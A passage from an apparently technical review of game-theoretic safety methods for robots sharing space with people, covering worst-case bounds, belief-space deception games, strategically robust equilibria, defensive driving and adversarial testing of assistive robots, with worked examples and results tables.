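The simulated distracted driver was distracted from the start, which gave the robot time to detect this. A driver who cooperates for several seconds and then looks down at a phone is a harder case. The robot judges drivers by their last two seconds of behavior, and just after the change, that window still contains mostly cooperative driving. Tian and colleagues don't report how long their robot takes to detect such a change. If two cars are closing at 20 m/s, every half-second of delay brings them 10 m closer.

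Faster detection would help, but it wouldn't restore the guarantee. Suppose the corridor robot is 1 m from a person, and its bound on the person's walking speed is 0.8 m/s. The unsafe set extends to 0.83 m, so the robot keeps going. The person then speeds up, and the robot correctly raises the bound to 1.6 m/s. The unsafe set now extends to 1.31 m, and the robot is already inside it. The first calculation relied on the bound staying at 0.8 m/s, although the robot's software was designed to change it.

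### Including the robot's learning in the game

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding the robot's beliefs to the state, which becomes a pair (x, b). As before, x describes the positions and speeds, while b lists the robot's probabilities for different types of person. When the robot looks ahead, it works out how the person's next actions would change b as well as x.

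The paper's main example is a robot car approaching someone who is crossing the road and may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. In the model, a pedestrian can cross in either direction at up to 2 m/s, while a rider can cross in only one direction but at up to 8 m/s. Each type θ therefore has its own action bound, U_θ. The robot guards against the bounds of all types that it considers likely enough:

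Û(x, b) = every action in any U_θ for which b(θ) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the designer chooses. The safety part of the calculation is then

V(x, b) = min{ ℓ(x), max over r of min over h in Û(x, b) of V(x′, b′) }

where x′ and b′ are the next state and the next beliefs. The full version also covers bounded sensor noise and requires the robot to reach its destination.

The guarantee depends on what Hu, Zhang and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*. Whenever the person acts, the robot must already have assigned a probability of at least ε to some type that could take that action. Under this hypothesis, for example, a person can't cross at 8 m/s while the robot assigns almost no probability to their being on a Segway. They must first do something that raises that probability. The robot never rules out a type permanently, and the calculation accounts for unlikely types becoming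 likely again.

In the corridor, suppose the robot believes the person is a slow walker, with a limit of 0.8 m/s. A fast walker would need at least 0.3 s of telltale movement to raise the robot's probability that they are fast above ε, and could exceed 0.8 m/s only after that. During the 0.6 s the robot needs to react and stop, the person could walk at 0.8 m/s for 0.3 s and then at 1.6 m/s for 0.3 s, covering 0.72 m in total. The safe gap is 1.07 m. A robot that expected its belief to stay the same would leave 0.83 m, which is too little, and one that ignored what it could learn would leave 1.31 m, which is more than it needs.

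The human in this game is an adversary who can deceive the robot. In one simulation, the human alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements for more than four seconds to hide their type. The robot turned left, and the human responded by moving in a direction that only a pedestrian could. This ruled out the fast Segway, so the robot turned right and passed in front of them. As with Sadigh's probing car, nobody had programmed the robot to test the human this way.

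### What the guarantee costs when the hypothesis fails

Hu, Zhang and colleagues first tested a simple five-dimensional version of the crossing, which they could solve accurately on a grid. They ran 1,000 simulated trials with each policy. In half of the comparison, the human respected the inference hypothesis with ε = 0.2. In the other half, the human could act as a type the robot gave a probability of only 0.05.

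| Robot guards against | Failures, hypothesis holds | Average time | Failures, hypothesis broken | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most likely type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Currently likely types, without planning for changes in belief | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| All types, always | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Likely types, with changes in belief (*Deception Game*) | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

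When the hypothesis held, the new policy never failed and took about 25 percent less time than guarding against every type. The policy in the second row, which used a similar threshold but didn't plan for changes in belief, was slower and less safe. When the hypothesis didn't hold, the new policy lost most of its safety advantage over the second-row policy, while guarding against every type still prevented all failures.

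A more realistic version added nine possible destinations for the human and had 18 dimensions, too many to solve on a grid, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the robot against a simulated adversary. The next table compares the new policy with one that guards against every type. "Unfinished" includes failures and trials in which the robot ran out of time.

| Simulated human | All types: failed | All types: unfinished | *Deception Game*: failed | *Deception Game*: unfinished |
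|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, respects the hypothesis | 22.3% | 84.6% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Hostile, can break the hypothesis | 8.1% | 84.4% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Hostile, doesn't use the robot's beliefs | 7.4% | 81.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Noisily rational | 5.2% | 54.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The new policy did much better in three of the four rows, including the one with a noisily rational human, which is closest to ordinary behaviour. In the second row, it failed more than four times as often as the cautious policy, because a hostile human who can act out of character can exploit any action the robot no longer guards against.

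The hypothesis held in the first row's trials, so an exact policy that started from a safe state would never have failed. The learned policy failed in 5.7 percent of them, and the cautious policy, which was meant to cover every type, failed more often. Either some trials started in unsafe states or the training didn't find the best response to the adversary. Hu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't offer a theoretical guarantee when reinforcement learning approximates the solution.

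Another test of the method used Motion Transformer, a neural network that predicts 64 possible paths for another vehicle. The combined state had 200 dimensions, 192 of which described the predictions. In a simulated junction, the other car learned to change the robot's predictions by making small movements, so that it could cut the robot off without leaving the predicted bound. The robot trained on the belief-space game still crossed safely, while a planner that only followed the latest predictions collided. The test covers only one junction and includes no failure rates.

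### Choosing the threshold

When ε is zero, the robot guards against every type and the method becomes the ordinary worst-case model. As ε rises, the robot makes more progress but ignores more possibilities. Hu, Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing ε by testing the robot's inferences on a large set of recorded encounters.

That should work well for common behaviour, but the hypothesis is chosen so that violations are rare. If 10,000 independent recordings contained no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300. The recordings also come from people who weren't trying to deceive the robot, so they can't show how often people would try to once they had learned how it reacts.

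In the one example that the paper examines in detail, the robot recovered from a mistaken starting belief. It began with a 92 percent belief that the person would not cross the road, and gave every other destination a probability below the threshold. The person crossed anyway and later reversed direction abruptly, which broke the hypothesis again. The robot updated its beliefs quickly enough to avoid a collision and reach its destination. Two less cautious policies collided with the person, and the policy that guarded against every type stopped and ran out of time.

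Any threshold also creates a sharp jump. With ε at 0.05, the robot ignores a type whose probability is 0.049, but at 0.051 it treats that type's worst action as seriously as the most likely one. A designer could avoid the jump by penalising the adversary for unlikely actions instead of forbidding them.

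## Is there a single game between the two models?

In an example from *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025), a robot car approaches a family waiting to cross the road. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In the equilibrium that is best for the car, it keeps its speed and the family waits, but if the family crosses anyway, the car's payoff is −50 and theirs is −100. If both sides play maximin, the car stops and the family waits, so neither makes progress. Slowing down while the family waits would reduce the car's payoff only a little and make a mistake much less harmful, but neither model's solution includes it.

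A designer can also use a game in which one setting gives ordinary general-sum play and another gives something close to worst-case planning. In Lanzetti and colleagues' version, each player prepares for the worst behaviour within a set centred on the other's equilibrium strategy. A set containing only that strategy gives a Nash equilibrium, and one containing every strategy gives maximin play. They report that for a suitable set size between these extremes, slowing down while the family waits is an equilibrium.

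### An adversary who pays to depart from the prediction

A penalty can do the same job as a set. Suppose the robot in the merge predicts that the driver will yield. It plans against an adversary who can make the driver go with any probability q, but who pays mq² for doing so. For m of at least 6.5, the robot's scores are

going: min over q of [3 − 13q + mq²] = 3 − 42.25/m

yielding: min over q of [2 − q + mq²] = 2 − 0.25/m

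The robot should therefore go if m is above 42 and yield otherwise. If the driver plans the same way and m is below 42, each does better by yielding, no matter what they predict the other will do. Both yielding is then the only equilibrium, and each gets 2. If m is above 42, there are again two equilibria in which one goes and the other yields.

Velasevic and colleagues apply this idea to tasks with many steps. The robot chooses the strategy r that minimises

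J(r) = max over d of [ C(r, d) − m × the sum over time of (d_t − h_t)² ]

where C is the robot's ordinary cost, d_t is the adversary's action at time t and h_t is the action that the person's equilibrium strategy prescribes. The person has an imagined adversary too. A *strategically robust dynamic equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can lower this robust cost by changing theirs alone.

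To see why a very large penalty returns Nash play, suppose that a departure of size δ from the prediction raises the robot's cost by aδ + bδ². After paying mδ², the adversary does best with

δ = a / (2(m − b)), which gains it a² / (4(m − b))

As m grows, both quantities shrink to zero. The adversary then follows the prediction, and the robot plays an ordinary best response to it. If every player plays a best response in this way, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

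The formula also shows why a designer can't reach the other extreme by lowering m to zero. Once m falls to b, the adversary always gains more from a larger departure than it loses, so it can raise the cost without limit and no plan has a finite score.

*H-infinity control*, a standard way to design controllers that tolerate disturbances, avoids this problem with a different penalty. It penalizes the adversary by s times the sum of d_t², which depends on the size of the adversary's actions and not on how far they depart from a prediction. If s is high enough for the problem to have a finite solution, the robot's cost can never exceed a fixed amount plus s times that sum. Velasevic and colleagues include both penalties. The action with the smallest total penalty is then the predicted one multiplied by m/(s + m). With s fixed above its threshold, lowering m to zero moves this action to doing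 nothing, and the prediction drops out. Ordinary Nash play needs a very large m and s = 0, so it belongs to the same family as H-infinity control, but a designer has to change both settings to get from one to the other.

H-infinity control differs from the worst-case model described earlier because it doesn't limit which actions the adversary can take. Instead, it penalizes the adversary for larger actions.

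The same is true of the safety guarantee that holds between the two models. By the definition of J, the robot's actual cost is at most J plus the penalty for what the person actually did, including any s charge. This bound is useful only for small departures. In the merge with m = 50, a robot that goes gets an average payoff of at least 2.155 − 50q². If the driver always goes, the bound is about −48, which is uninformative because the worst possible payoff is −10.

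### What the penalty buys

In the Nash equilibrium of the table-carrying example, the tilt shrinks by only about 2 percent per step. When Velasevic and colleagues make the robot robust, with m = 1.2, and leave the person playing an ordinary best response, the tilt shrinks by about 54 percent per step.

In the solution, the robot does all the work for most of the task, because the person's best response to such a strong partner is to do nothing. The tilt would still shrink if the person pushed the wrong way by half the current tilt at every step, but the robot's correction for a given tilt is about six times what would be optimal if it were working alone. This protects well against an unhelpful partner, but the robot loses the help that a cooperative one could give.

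The method can also rule out multiple equilibria. For games in which players fix whole plans, Velasevic and colleagues prove that if each player's own costs curve strongly enough relative to the coupling that the penalties create, the equilibrium is unique and a simple gradient method will find it. In one symmetric two-player example with s = 0, this condition holds for m between about 1.2 and 6.8. It fails near Nash play, where the coupling is too strong, and near the point where the adversary's problem breaks down. With s = 1, it holds for every m below 8.

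In linear-quadratic games with feedback strategies and a fixed end, a program can check the conditions for a unique equilibrium as it works backwards from the end. Without a fixed end, there may be no ordinary Nash equilibrium, or there may be many. If s is above its threshold and m is small enough, there is exactly one equilibrium within a chosen range of strategies, and repeated best responses converge to it.

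These theorems don't determine who goes first in a real merge. They require costs that are convex in the state, which roughly means that a state halfway between two others never costs more than their average. Collision-avoidance costs usually aren't convex, since passing someone on the left or the right is safe but steering halfway between the two hits them. Even in the small merge table, both cars yield at the single equilibrium below m = 42, but on a road one of them eventually has to go.

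### Robustness in simulation

Velasevic and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, without human participants. In the first, two players steer a number from 1 to 0 in three steps, and one of them makes a constant random error. Over 100,000 runs, making the other player robust lowered its median cost from 5.18 to 4.40 and its 95th percentile from 43.74 to 33.03. It also raised the 5th percentile from 0.07 to 0.65, because the robust player worked harder than necessary when the error was harmless.

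The second experiment uses a network with one central player connected to four others, called leaves. The table shows the central player's cost when all four leaves follow their equilibrium strategies and when two of them turn hostile.

| Central player | Ordinary leaves | Two hostile leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 2.45 | 19.70 |
| Robust | 4.51 | 9.18 |

The robust controller nearly doubles the cost in ordinary conditions and halves it under attack. It lowers the average cost only if the attack happens in more than about 16 percent of runs. The controller was designed for this particular attack, so it might help less against other kinds of misbehaviour.

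Robustness sometimes improved ordinary performance too, which Velasevic and colleagues call a "free lunch". In both experiments above, the players' total cost fell over part of the range of m even when nobody misbehaved. Players who fear that others will do too little do more themselves, which brings the group closer to its target. In a simulated contest between four firms for market share, each firm's return rose from 3.69 to 5.46 as m fell from 0.4 to 0.05. In a competition over quantities, returns peaked at 52.97 when m was 2 and fell to 48.48 when m was 1.

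It isn't clear that a robot would benefit in the same way with people. The firms did better because all of them were robust and so produced less, which raised their profits at their customers' expense. A person who shares a road with a robot isn't solving the same robust game, and may respond to extra effort from the robot by doing less, as in the table example.

The experiment closest to driving has four vehicles in a single lane. With m = 160, vehicles that started too close together opened up gaps slightly larger than the desired 20 units, while with m = 1,000 they approached 20 from below. When they started 20 apart, m made no difference. A short gap adds to a vehicle's cost but breaks no constraint, so the method doesn't guarantee a minimum distance. The designer sets m by hand instead of estimating it from data about people, and can choose a different value for each neighbour. Estimating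 m would be difficult because the right value depends on the units of the cost. For example, if the crash penalty in the merge were 10,000 instead of 10, the threshold of 42 would become about 25 million.

### A budget in place of a price

Qin, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization*, use a limit that is easier to interpret. Their adversary pays nothing, but its total departure from another aircraft's planned controls can't exceed a budget ε:

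sum over time of (planned control − adversary's control)² ≤ ε²

A budget of zero gives Nash play. For each moment in the plan, the adversary separately finds the departure from Nash play that would bring the two aircraft closest at that moment. This is at least as cautious as making the adversary commit to a single path.

In the tests, an aircraft's position changes by a tenth of its control at each of 20 steps, and ε is 2. The adversary can therefore shift the other aircraft by 0.2 units after one step and by about 0.89 after twenty. When two aircraft started about 2 units apart and flew head-on, the robust method moved their paths 2.3 times as far from the ordinary equilibrium as when they flew side by side. Raising the penalty for closeness moved the paths by similar amounts in both cases. The robust method took 1.4 to 2 times as long to compute, with up to eight aircraft.

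This is a sensible way to concentrate caution where a small error could cause a collision. The proof assumes that all the aircraft move in the same way and use the same budget, which a fleet of identical drones could satisfy but a robot and a person could not. The guarantee is a limit on the closeness cost for departures within the budget. Qin and colleagues leave a guaranteed minimum separation to future work, and they don't derive ε from measurements of real flights.

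### Hostile for the first few seconds

A designer can also divide the game by time. In *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, the robot gives every other road user an objective that changes at a chosen moment, T_adv:

- before T_adv, they try to reduce their squared distance from the robot;
- after T_adv, they try to avoid coming closer than a set minimum distance.

Throughout the 15-second plan, they also care about their lane, speed and effort. Only the robot has to keep the minimum distance as a hard constraint, so it can't rely on anyone else to keep that distance. Setting T_adv to zero gives an ordinary general-sum game.

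In the first simulation, a car approaches from the opposite direction on a two-lane road. With T_adv at zero, the robot stays close to its lane because it expects the other driver to help avoid a collision. With T_adv at 5 seconds, it swerves outwards. A small swerve is enough because it delays any possible collision until after T_adv, when the robot assumes the other driver no longer wants one.

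In the second simulation, an oncoming car turns left across the robot's path while a pedestrian crosses. According to a shorter version of the paper, the robot steers left around the turning car when T_adv is zero, slows down when it is 0.5 seconds, and accelerates to get ahead when it is 1 second. Planning for a longer adversarial period can therefore make a robot drive faster. The program solved each of these games in about 0.75 seconds or less.

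The corridor example shows what this approach saves. Suppose the person approaches at 1.6 m/s until T_adv and then stands still. The robot takes 0.6 seconds to react and stop, and travels 0.35 m in that time.

| T_adv | Person travels | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0.35 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.48 m | 0.83 m |
| 0.6 s or more | 0.96 m | 1.31 m |

At 0.6 seconds, the robot already keeps the full worst-case gap because it has stopped before the person becomes cooperative. A car at high speed needs much longer to avoid a collision, so more depends on how quickly a distracted driver looks up.

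The paper suggests choosing the largest T_adv that keeps the robot's plan close to the ordinary one. This seems backwards, because the amount of protection then depends on how little it changes the plan. It would be better to base T_adv on measurements of how long drivers look away. For future versions, the paper proposes using a longer T_adv for drivers who seem more dangerous, or moving the hostile period to the end of the plan for a driver who is cooperative now but might run a red light later.

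Whatever the value of T_adv, the robot's guarantee is weaker than the one the unsafe set provides. The solver finds one local equilibrium, and the distance constraint holds along the path that this equilibrium predicts, but another permitted attack might violate it. Even if T_adv covered the whole plan, the game wouldn't become the worst-case model, because the imagined drivers' objectives would still include their lanes and speeds. Frequent replanning should help, since every new plan begins with a new hostile period, but the paper hasn't tested this with human drivers.

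### Worst-case planning at critical states

Lo, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, reserve the worst case for the moments when a collision is possible. They score a robot's plan as

average over predicted h of (rewards before the final period) + min over h of (value of the final period)

The robot relies on its prediction until the final period, when it and the pedestrian either get past each other or collide.

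The planner searches sequences of one-second actions up to four seconds ahead. Before extending a sequence, it checks whether a pedestrian could cause a collision by changing speed by up to 0.7 m/s, and discards the sequence if so. A collision here means coming within 0.8 m while the robot is moving faster than 0.3 m/s. The robot can therefore nearly always make itself "safe" by slowing down, much as it can under passive safety.

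Lo and colleagues watched people respond to a robot in a public atrium, then simulated three types of pedestrian: cautious, aggressive and cooperative. The robot always predicted that pedestrians would behave like the cooperative type. In the test with one pedestrian, it never collided with any of the three types, but aggressive pedestrians delayed it by 1.60 seconds on average, compared with 0.66 seconds for cooperative ones.

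They then ran 20 trials with three pedestrians of random types and compared three planners.

| Planner | First plan included slowing to 0.3 m/s | Robot did slow to 0.3 m/s | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case throughout | 100% | 100% | 4.95 s |
| Prediction, with a safety check while moving | 30% | 100% | 3.35 s |
| Worst case at critical states | 85% | 100% | 3.22 s |

None of the three planners collided, whereas a planner that relied on prediction with no safety check collided in 70 percent of trials. Planning for the worst case only at critical states cut the delay by 35 percent compared with doing so throughout. However, the simpler planner in the second row did almost as well, and with 20 trials the difference of 0.13 seconds could easily be chance. The clearer benefit is that the robot planned in advance to slow down. By the table's figures, unplanned slowing fell from 70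 percent of trials to 15 percent, which should make the robot's movements smoother and easier for people to read.

The collision check is a hard constraint, but it covers departures from the prediction only in the period being checked and assumes that people have followed the prediction until then. Lo and colleagues exclude adversarial pedestrians, who might start a new conflict after the robot has passed. The designer sets both speeds. Lo and colleagues justify 0.3 m/s by arguing that people easily avoid slow objects. They give no data to support the 0.7 m/s limit, but they note that a robot could adjust it while moving.

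### A limit on the loss from trusting a prediction

Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, let the designer choose directly how much the robot may lose. Their method, Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety, uses a prediction of the other player's behaviour and two numbers. The weight w is the probability that the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the method assumes that the other player knows the robot's strategy and plays a best response. The risk factor r is how far below its maximin value the robot's average payoff may fall. The robot chooses the strategy that maximises

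w × (payoff against the prediction) + (1 − w) × (payoff against a best response)

on condition that its average payoff against every possible action is at least its maximin value minus r. With r at zero this is maximin play. With a large r, it ranges from leading a Stackelberg game (w = 0) to trusting the prediction completely (w = 1).

In the merge, a robot that goes with probability g averages 1 − 11g against a driver who always goes. The robot's maximin value is 1, so g can be at most r/11. With r = 1, the robot can go in one merge out of eleven, which is just often enough to make yielding the best response for a driver who knows g. If the driver yields, the robot averages 2.09. If the driver always goes anyway, the robot averages zero, as the condition allows, and crashes in one merge out of eleven. The method guarantees an average payoff, so it can't enforce a rule against collisions.

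Damer and Gini demonstrate the method on a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors in which some pairs of moves benefit both players. The maximin value is 0. With r = 1.5 and a prediction that the opponent will play rock, the method has two possible answers.

| Weight on the prediction | Payoff if the prediction is right | Payoff against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 or above | 1.5 | −0.5 |

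The opponent has two best responses to that strategy. One gives the player 0.7 and the other gives −0.1, but a small change to the strategy would remove the tie.

The program can learn both w and r from experience. It raises w when the opponent's past moves fit the prediction better than they fit a best response. It raises r a little in each round, adds any winnings above the maximin value and subtracts any losses. In simulated matches of 100 rounds, the program needed 10 to 20 rounds to recognise an opponent who always played a best response, and then earned more than the maximin value. Against an opponent who tried to minimise its payoff, it soon settled on maximin play. It did worse against an opponent who played predictably for 50 rounds and then began to exploit what the program had learned. By then the program had a large r and a high w, and it was slow to change its strategy.

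This way of setting r suits repeated games with small stakes, but it would be dangerous on a road. Each time the robot and a driver both yield, the robot's payoff is 1 more than its maximin value, so r rises by more than 1. After eleven such merges, r is above 11 and the robot may go every time. The rule lets the robot risk a crash because it saved time in earlier merges, although that saved time does nothing to protect the next driver.

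## Which assumption suits which situation?

Whether a robot should rely on a driver to yield depends on how bad a crash would be and how often drivers fail to yield. Suppose a crash gives the robot a payoff of −C, and the merge table's other payoffs stay the same. Suppose also that with probability ε the driver goes regardless of what the robot does, and otherwise yields. Going is then worth 3 − (C + 3)ε to the robot on average and yielding is worth 2 − ε, so going is better only if ε is below 1/(C + 2). With the merge table's crash payoff of −10, the robot should go only if the chance that the driver goes too is below 1 in 12.

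| Cost of a crash, C | Go only if ε is below | Merges needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 12 | about 35 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in a million | about 3 million |

The last column gives the number of independent merges designers need to observe, without seeing any driver go regardless, to be 95 percent confident that ε is below the threshold. If one driver does go regardless, the number needed in the last row rises from 3 million to about 4.7 million.

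A loss of a million units is not extreme. One unit in the table is the time the robot gains by going first instead of hesitating along with the driver. If that is five seconds, a million units is 58 days. A crash that takes 40 years off someone's life is a loss of about 250 million units in time alone, so the threshold would be about 1 in 250 million.

At these levels, a planner that optimizes only the average outcome behaves like the worst-case model, even without assuming that drivers are hostile. It yields because nobody has enough data to show that ε is low enough, particularly as the recorded merges must resemble the ones the robot will face.

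A model of the driver can't easily fill the gap. The noisily rational model assumes that people rarely make mistakes with serious consequences, so it predicts the lowest probabilities for the worst crashes. With β at 0.1, raising C from 10 to 1,000 for both sides cuts the predicted chance that a driver goes in front of a committed robot from 25 percent to less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. That prediction is not a reliable guide to what a driver who isn't looking will do.

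The rule also assumes that yielding is safe. If yielding leads to an equally bad crash with probability δ, the robot should go when ε is below roughly δ + 1/(C + 2). As C grows, 1/(C + 2) approaches zero, and the robot should choose whichever action is less likely to cause a crash. Severe harm therefore favours yielding only when yielding is safer, which may not be true for a car that would have to stop at the end of a slip road.

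### Five questions for a designer

The severity of the possible harm determines C, and whether the harm can be undone affects how designers can learn ε. A robot that occasionally knocks over a cup can gather its own data on how often people reach across it, but nobody should estimate the frequency of fatal mistakes by letting them happen. Designers should also consider who bears the harm. In driving, for example, C should include an injury to the other driver, even though the robot's passenger is the one who saves time.

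Can the robot prevent the harm alone? Suppose that when the driver goes regardless, the robot can still break off the merge in a fraction *a* of cases, and is then no worse off than if it had yielded. The threshold becomes

ε < 1/(2 − a + (1 − a)C)

If C is a million and the robot can break off 99 percent of the time, the threshold rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000. If the robot can always break off, the threshold is 1 and it may always try. This is the best argument for putting a safety filter under a general-sum planner, because a robot that can reliably break off doesn't need accurate predictions.

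Worst-case planning can fail to produce a plan when the task needs the person's cooperation. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a robot arm and a person take turns placing or removing blocks on a three-by-three grid. The robot has to keep returning to arrangements in which at least four cells are full and no two full cells are side by side. No strategy achieves this against every possible person, because a person can keep undoing the robot's work.

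The robot instead watches what the person is doing and adapts. If the person keeps filling a diagonal, the robot can fill the corners, which satisfies its own task without getting in the person's way. If it kept trying to fill the middle cell of each side, the two would block each other indefinitely, because those cells touch the centre, which every diagonal needs. The robot asks the person for help, such as removing a particular block, only when adapting isn't enough. It is guaranteed to satisfy its task only if the person eventually does what it asks.

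Gitelson and colleagues distinguish requirements that something bad never happens from requirements that something good eventually happens. A filter can enforce the first kind, but it can't break a deadlock in which everyone is safe and nobody makes progress. For many robots, it makes sense to plan for the worst case when preventing bad outcomes and to rely on cooperation when pursuing good ones.

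The choice also depends on how well the human model has been validated. A low average prediction error is weak evidence that the model predicts the rare actions that matter here. A designer should compare the amount of relevant data with the last column of the first table, and check that the data include people who were distracted or unfamiliar with robots. A model that isn't accurate enough to rely on when someone could be injured may still be accurate enough for choosing a route.

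People who meet the same robot repeatedly may learn to exploit it, as some did with the driverless minibuses, so an ε measured in the first week may be too low by the end of the year. Repeated contact also helps, because an employer can train the people and the robot can learn their habits. Drivers who rarely meet the same car twice may still learn to exploit its software if they meet thousands of cars running it.

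### Six situations compared

The table applies four of these questions. It leaves out validation, which depends more on the particular human model than on the setting.

| Situation | Worst likely harm | Can the robot prevent it alone? | Does the task need cooperation? | Do the same people return? | Assumption that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | Crushing | Yes, by stopping | Rarely | Yes | Worst case |
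| Highway merge | Death | Partly | In heavy traffic | Rarely, but they meet similar cars | General-sum planner, worst-case filter with a limited bound |
| Dense crowd | A bump or fall | Mostly, by slowing down | Yes | Sometimes | General-sum planner with a low speed limit |
| Drone near a worker | Cuts or eye injury | Usually, by flying away | No | Yes | Worst case with an adjustable bound |
| Physical assistance | Injury to a frail person | Partly, by limiting force | Yes | Yes | Shared or general-sum objective, with force limits |
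| Racing or security | Injury or damage | Partly | No | Often | Zero-sum contest above a worst-case filter |

An industrial arm can stop itself and seldom needs anyone to make room, so the main drawback of worst-case planning is the time the arm spends slowed or stopped. The industrial separation rules already take this approach. Hu notes, however, that in some fabrication tasks an interruption can leave an uneven surface or an incomplete structure, and proposes adding lights, vibrations or sounds to guide the worker away before the arm has to stop. The arm then depends on the worker's cooperation to finish the job well, but not to avoid hitting them.

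In a highway merge, a filter that guards against every physically possible action by other drivers may never let the robot into heavy traffic, and no filter can stop another driver from hitting it. A general-sum planner is better at choosing a gap, while a filter can guard against foreseeable braking and acceleration. The robot should begin the merge while it has enough road left to abandon it, because at the end of the slip road it has fewer chances to do so and stopping is more dangerous.

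In a dense crowd, a robot should rely more on people to make room because of the freezing robot problem, and a designer can make that safer by slowing the robot down so that a collision does less harm. A 50 kg robot has 25 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s but only about 2 at 0.3 m/s. If the penalty for a bump at the lower speed is no more than 10 units, the robot can move into a gap as long as people make room more than eleven times out of twelve. It should be more careful in a hospital corridor, where even a slow bump could knock someone over.

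Stopping isn't enough to make a drone safe near a worker, because its rotors still spin while it hovers. But the drone can usually fly out of reach without the worker's help, so planning for the worst case sacrifices fairly little efficiency. How much it sacrifices depends on the bound set on how far a person might depart from their predicted path. In Christie and Losey's simulations with one to ten people, a wider bound led to fewer collisions but longer routes.

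The study also tested wrong predictions. The simulated people ignored, avoided or followed the robot, and the robot predicted one of these three behaviours. Collisions were generally rarest when the prediction was right. A robot that expected people to follow it kept further away from them, which made it somewhat worse at reaching its goal. If designers can't predict how workers will react to a drone, a pessimistic prediction and a wide limit seem a reasonable starting point.

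The worst-case model is hardest to apply to physical assistance. A robot that dresses someone or hands them a cup has to come within reach, so its designer can't treat all contact as failure. A robot that guarded against every movement a patient could make would probably keep its arm away from the patient. When a person and a robot carry a load together, as in Pustilnik and Borrelli's simulations, the person can always let go. The robot has to rely on some cooperation, and its designer needs to know which plausible failures to cooperate would be dangerous.

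### Between natural and adversarial movement

*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to find these departures. A simulated robot arm scratches an itch on a seated person's arm, but only the person knows where the itch is. Both are rewarded when the robot scratches the right place and penalized when it touches the person anywhere else, so they share an objective.

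The researchers first train a robot to help a simulated person, then train a second simulated person to make the robot fail. That person maximizes

−(robot's reward) − m × (difference from ordinary movement)

The parameter m sets the person's penalty for behaving unusually, like the adversary's penalty for departing from a prediction. When m is zero, the person is purely hostile, and when it is very high, they move almost exactly like the original person. A classifier learns to tell the two people's movements apart, and a movement counts as natural if the classifier misclassifies it as the original person's.

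The method, called RIGID, repeats this for many values of m to trace a *natural-adversarial frontier*, the set of human behaviours for which no other behaviour found is both more natural and more harmful. A smaller area under the frontier means a more robust robot. The frontier's shape also matters, because a robot that fails only when people thrash about is safer than one that fails when they shift slightly in their seat.

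The ordinary robots succeeded almost every time with the person they had trained with. But RIGID found many failures where the classifier attributed 40 to 80 percent of the movements to the original person.

To see whether people would find worse failures, He and colleagues had eight novices use two of the robots in virtual reality, and then one of the researchers tried to make the robots fail. All of the resulting behaviour fell inside the frontiers. The researcher found the robot with the larger area easier to break, because just extending an arm could send it into an unstable spin. In a separate test, 15 novices compared movements from RIGID with movements from users that had similar naturalness scores, and saw no large difference in how closely they resembled the original.

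The method can also compare ways of training a robot.

| Training method | Area under frontier (lower is better) | Success with ordinary simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| Randomised human behaviour | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which learns from varied human behaviour | 0.668 | 95% |
| Extra training on failures that RIGID found | 0.473 | 100% |

He et al. write that the existing robust methods improved on ordinary training, but in their own figures PALM has a larger area than ordinary training. The last method did best on both measures. That result is promising but somewhat flattering, because the robot trained on failures found by the same kind of search used to test it.

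"Natural" here means similar to a simulated person, and the classifier assesses each moment separately, so it can miss an odd sequence of ordinary postures. Results from eight novices and one expert also can't rule out that someone else would find a worse failure. The frontier is more useful for finding weaknesses before a trial with patients than for certifying that none remain. Unlike the worst-case model, it doesn't require designers to set a single limit on unusual behaviour before they know which behaviours cause trouble.

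### When the opponent is real

An observed ε is a poor guide in racing and security because the opponent chooses it. An intruder who finds a movement that reliably gets past a patrol robot will use it every time, however rare it was in the training data.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a contest in which two four-legged robots try to reach opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues prove that such a game is zero-sum if the rules always blame exactly one player. When the robots collide, the one that was approaching the other faster is at fault.

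Unlike in the merge, where both players lose in a crash, a player under the touchdown rules gains by getting the other to run into them, much like the adversary in the worst-case safety model. But only the score is zero-sum, because a human player who wins this way could still be hurt. A designer should therefore keep the robot's safety limits separate from its objective of winning.

Wu and colleagues do this in two stages. They first train a safety filter against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail, then train the robot to win with the filter on, so that it learns tactics that work within the filter's limits. They prove that with perfect filters, an equilibrium strategy in the filtered game can't be exploited by any opponent who also plays safely. An opponent who plays recklessly might do better in the contest, but a perfect filter would still keep the robot safe.

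The filter used in practice is a learned approximation. In simulation, the method had the highest win rate of the nine methods compared, with 3,900 trials for each pairing, and was the hardest to exploit. The researchers measured exploitability using the strongest opponent they tested, so an untested one might find a weakness. They also tested the robot against a human opponent whose tactics it hadn't encountered in training.

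### Chatbots and AI advisers

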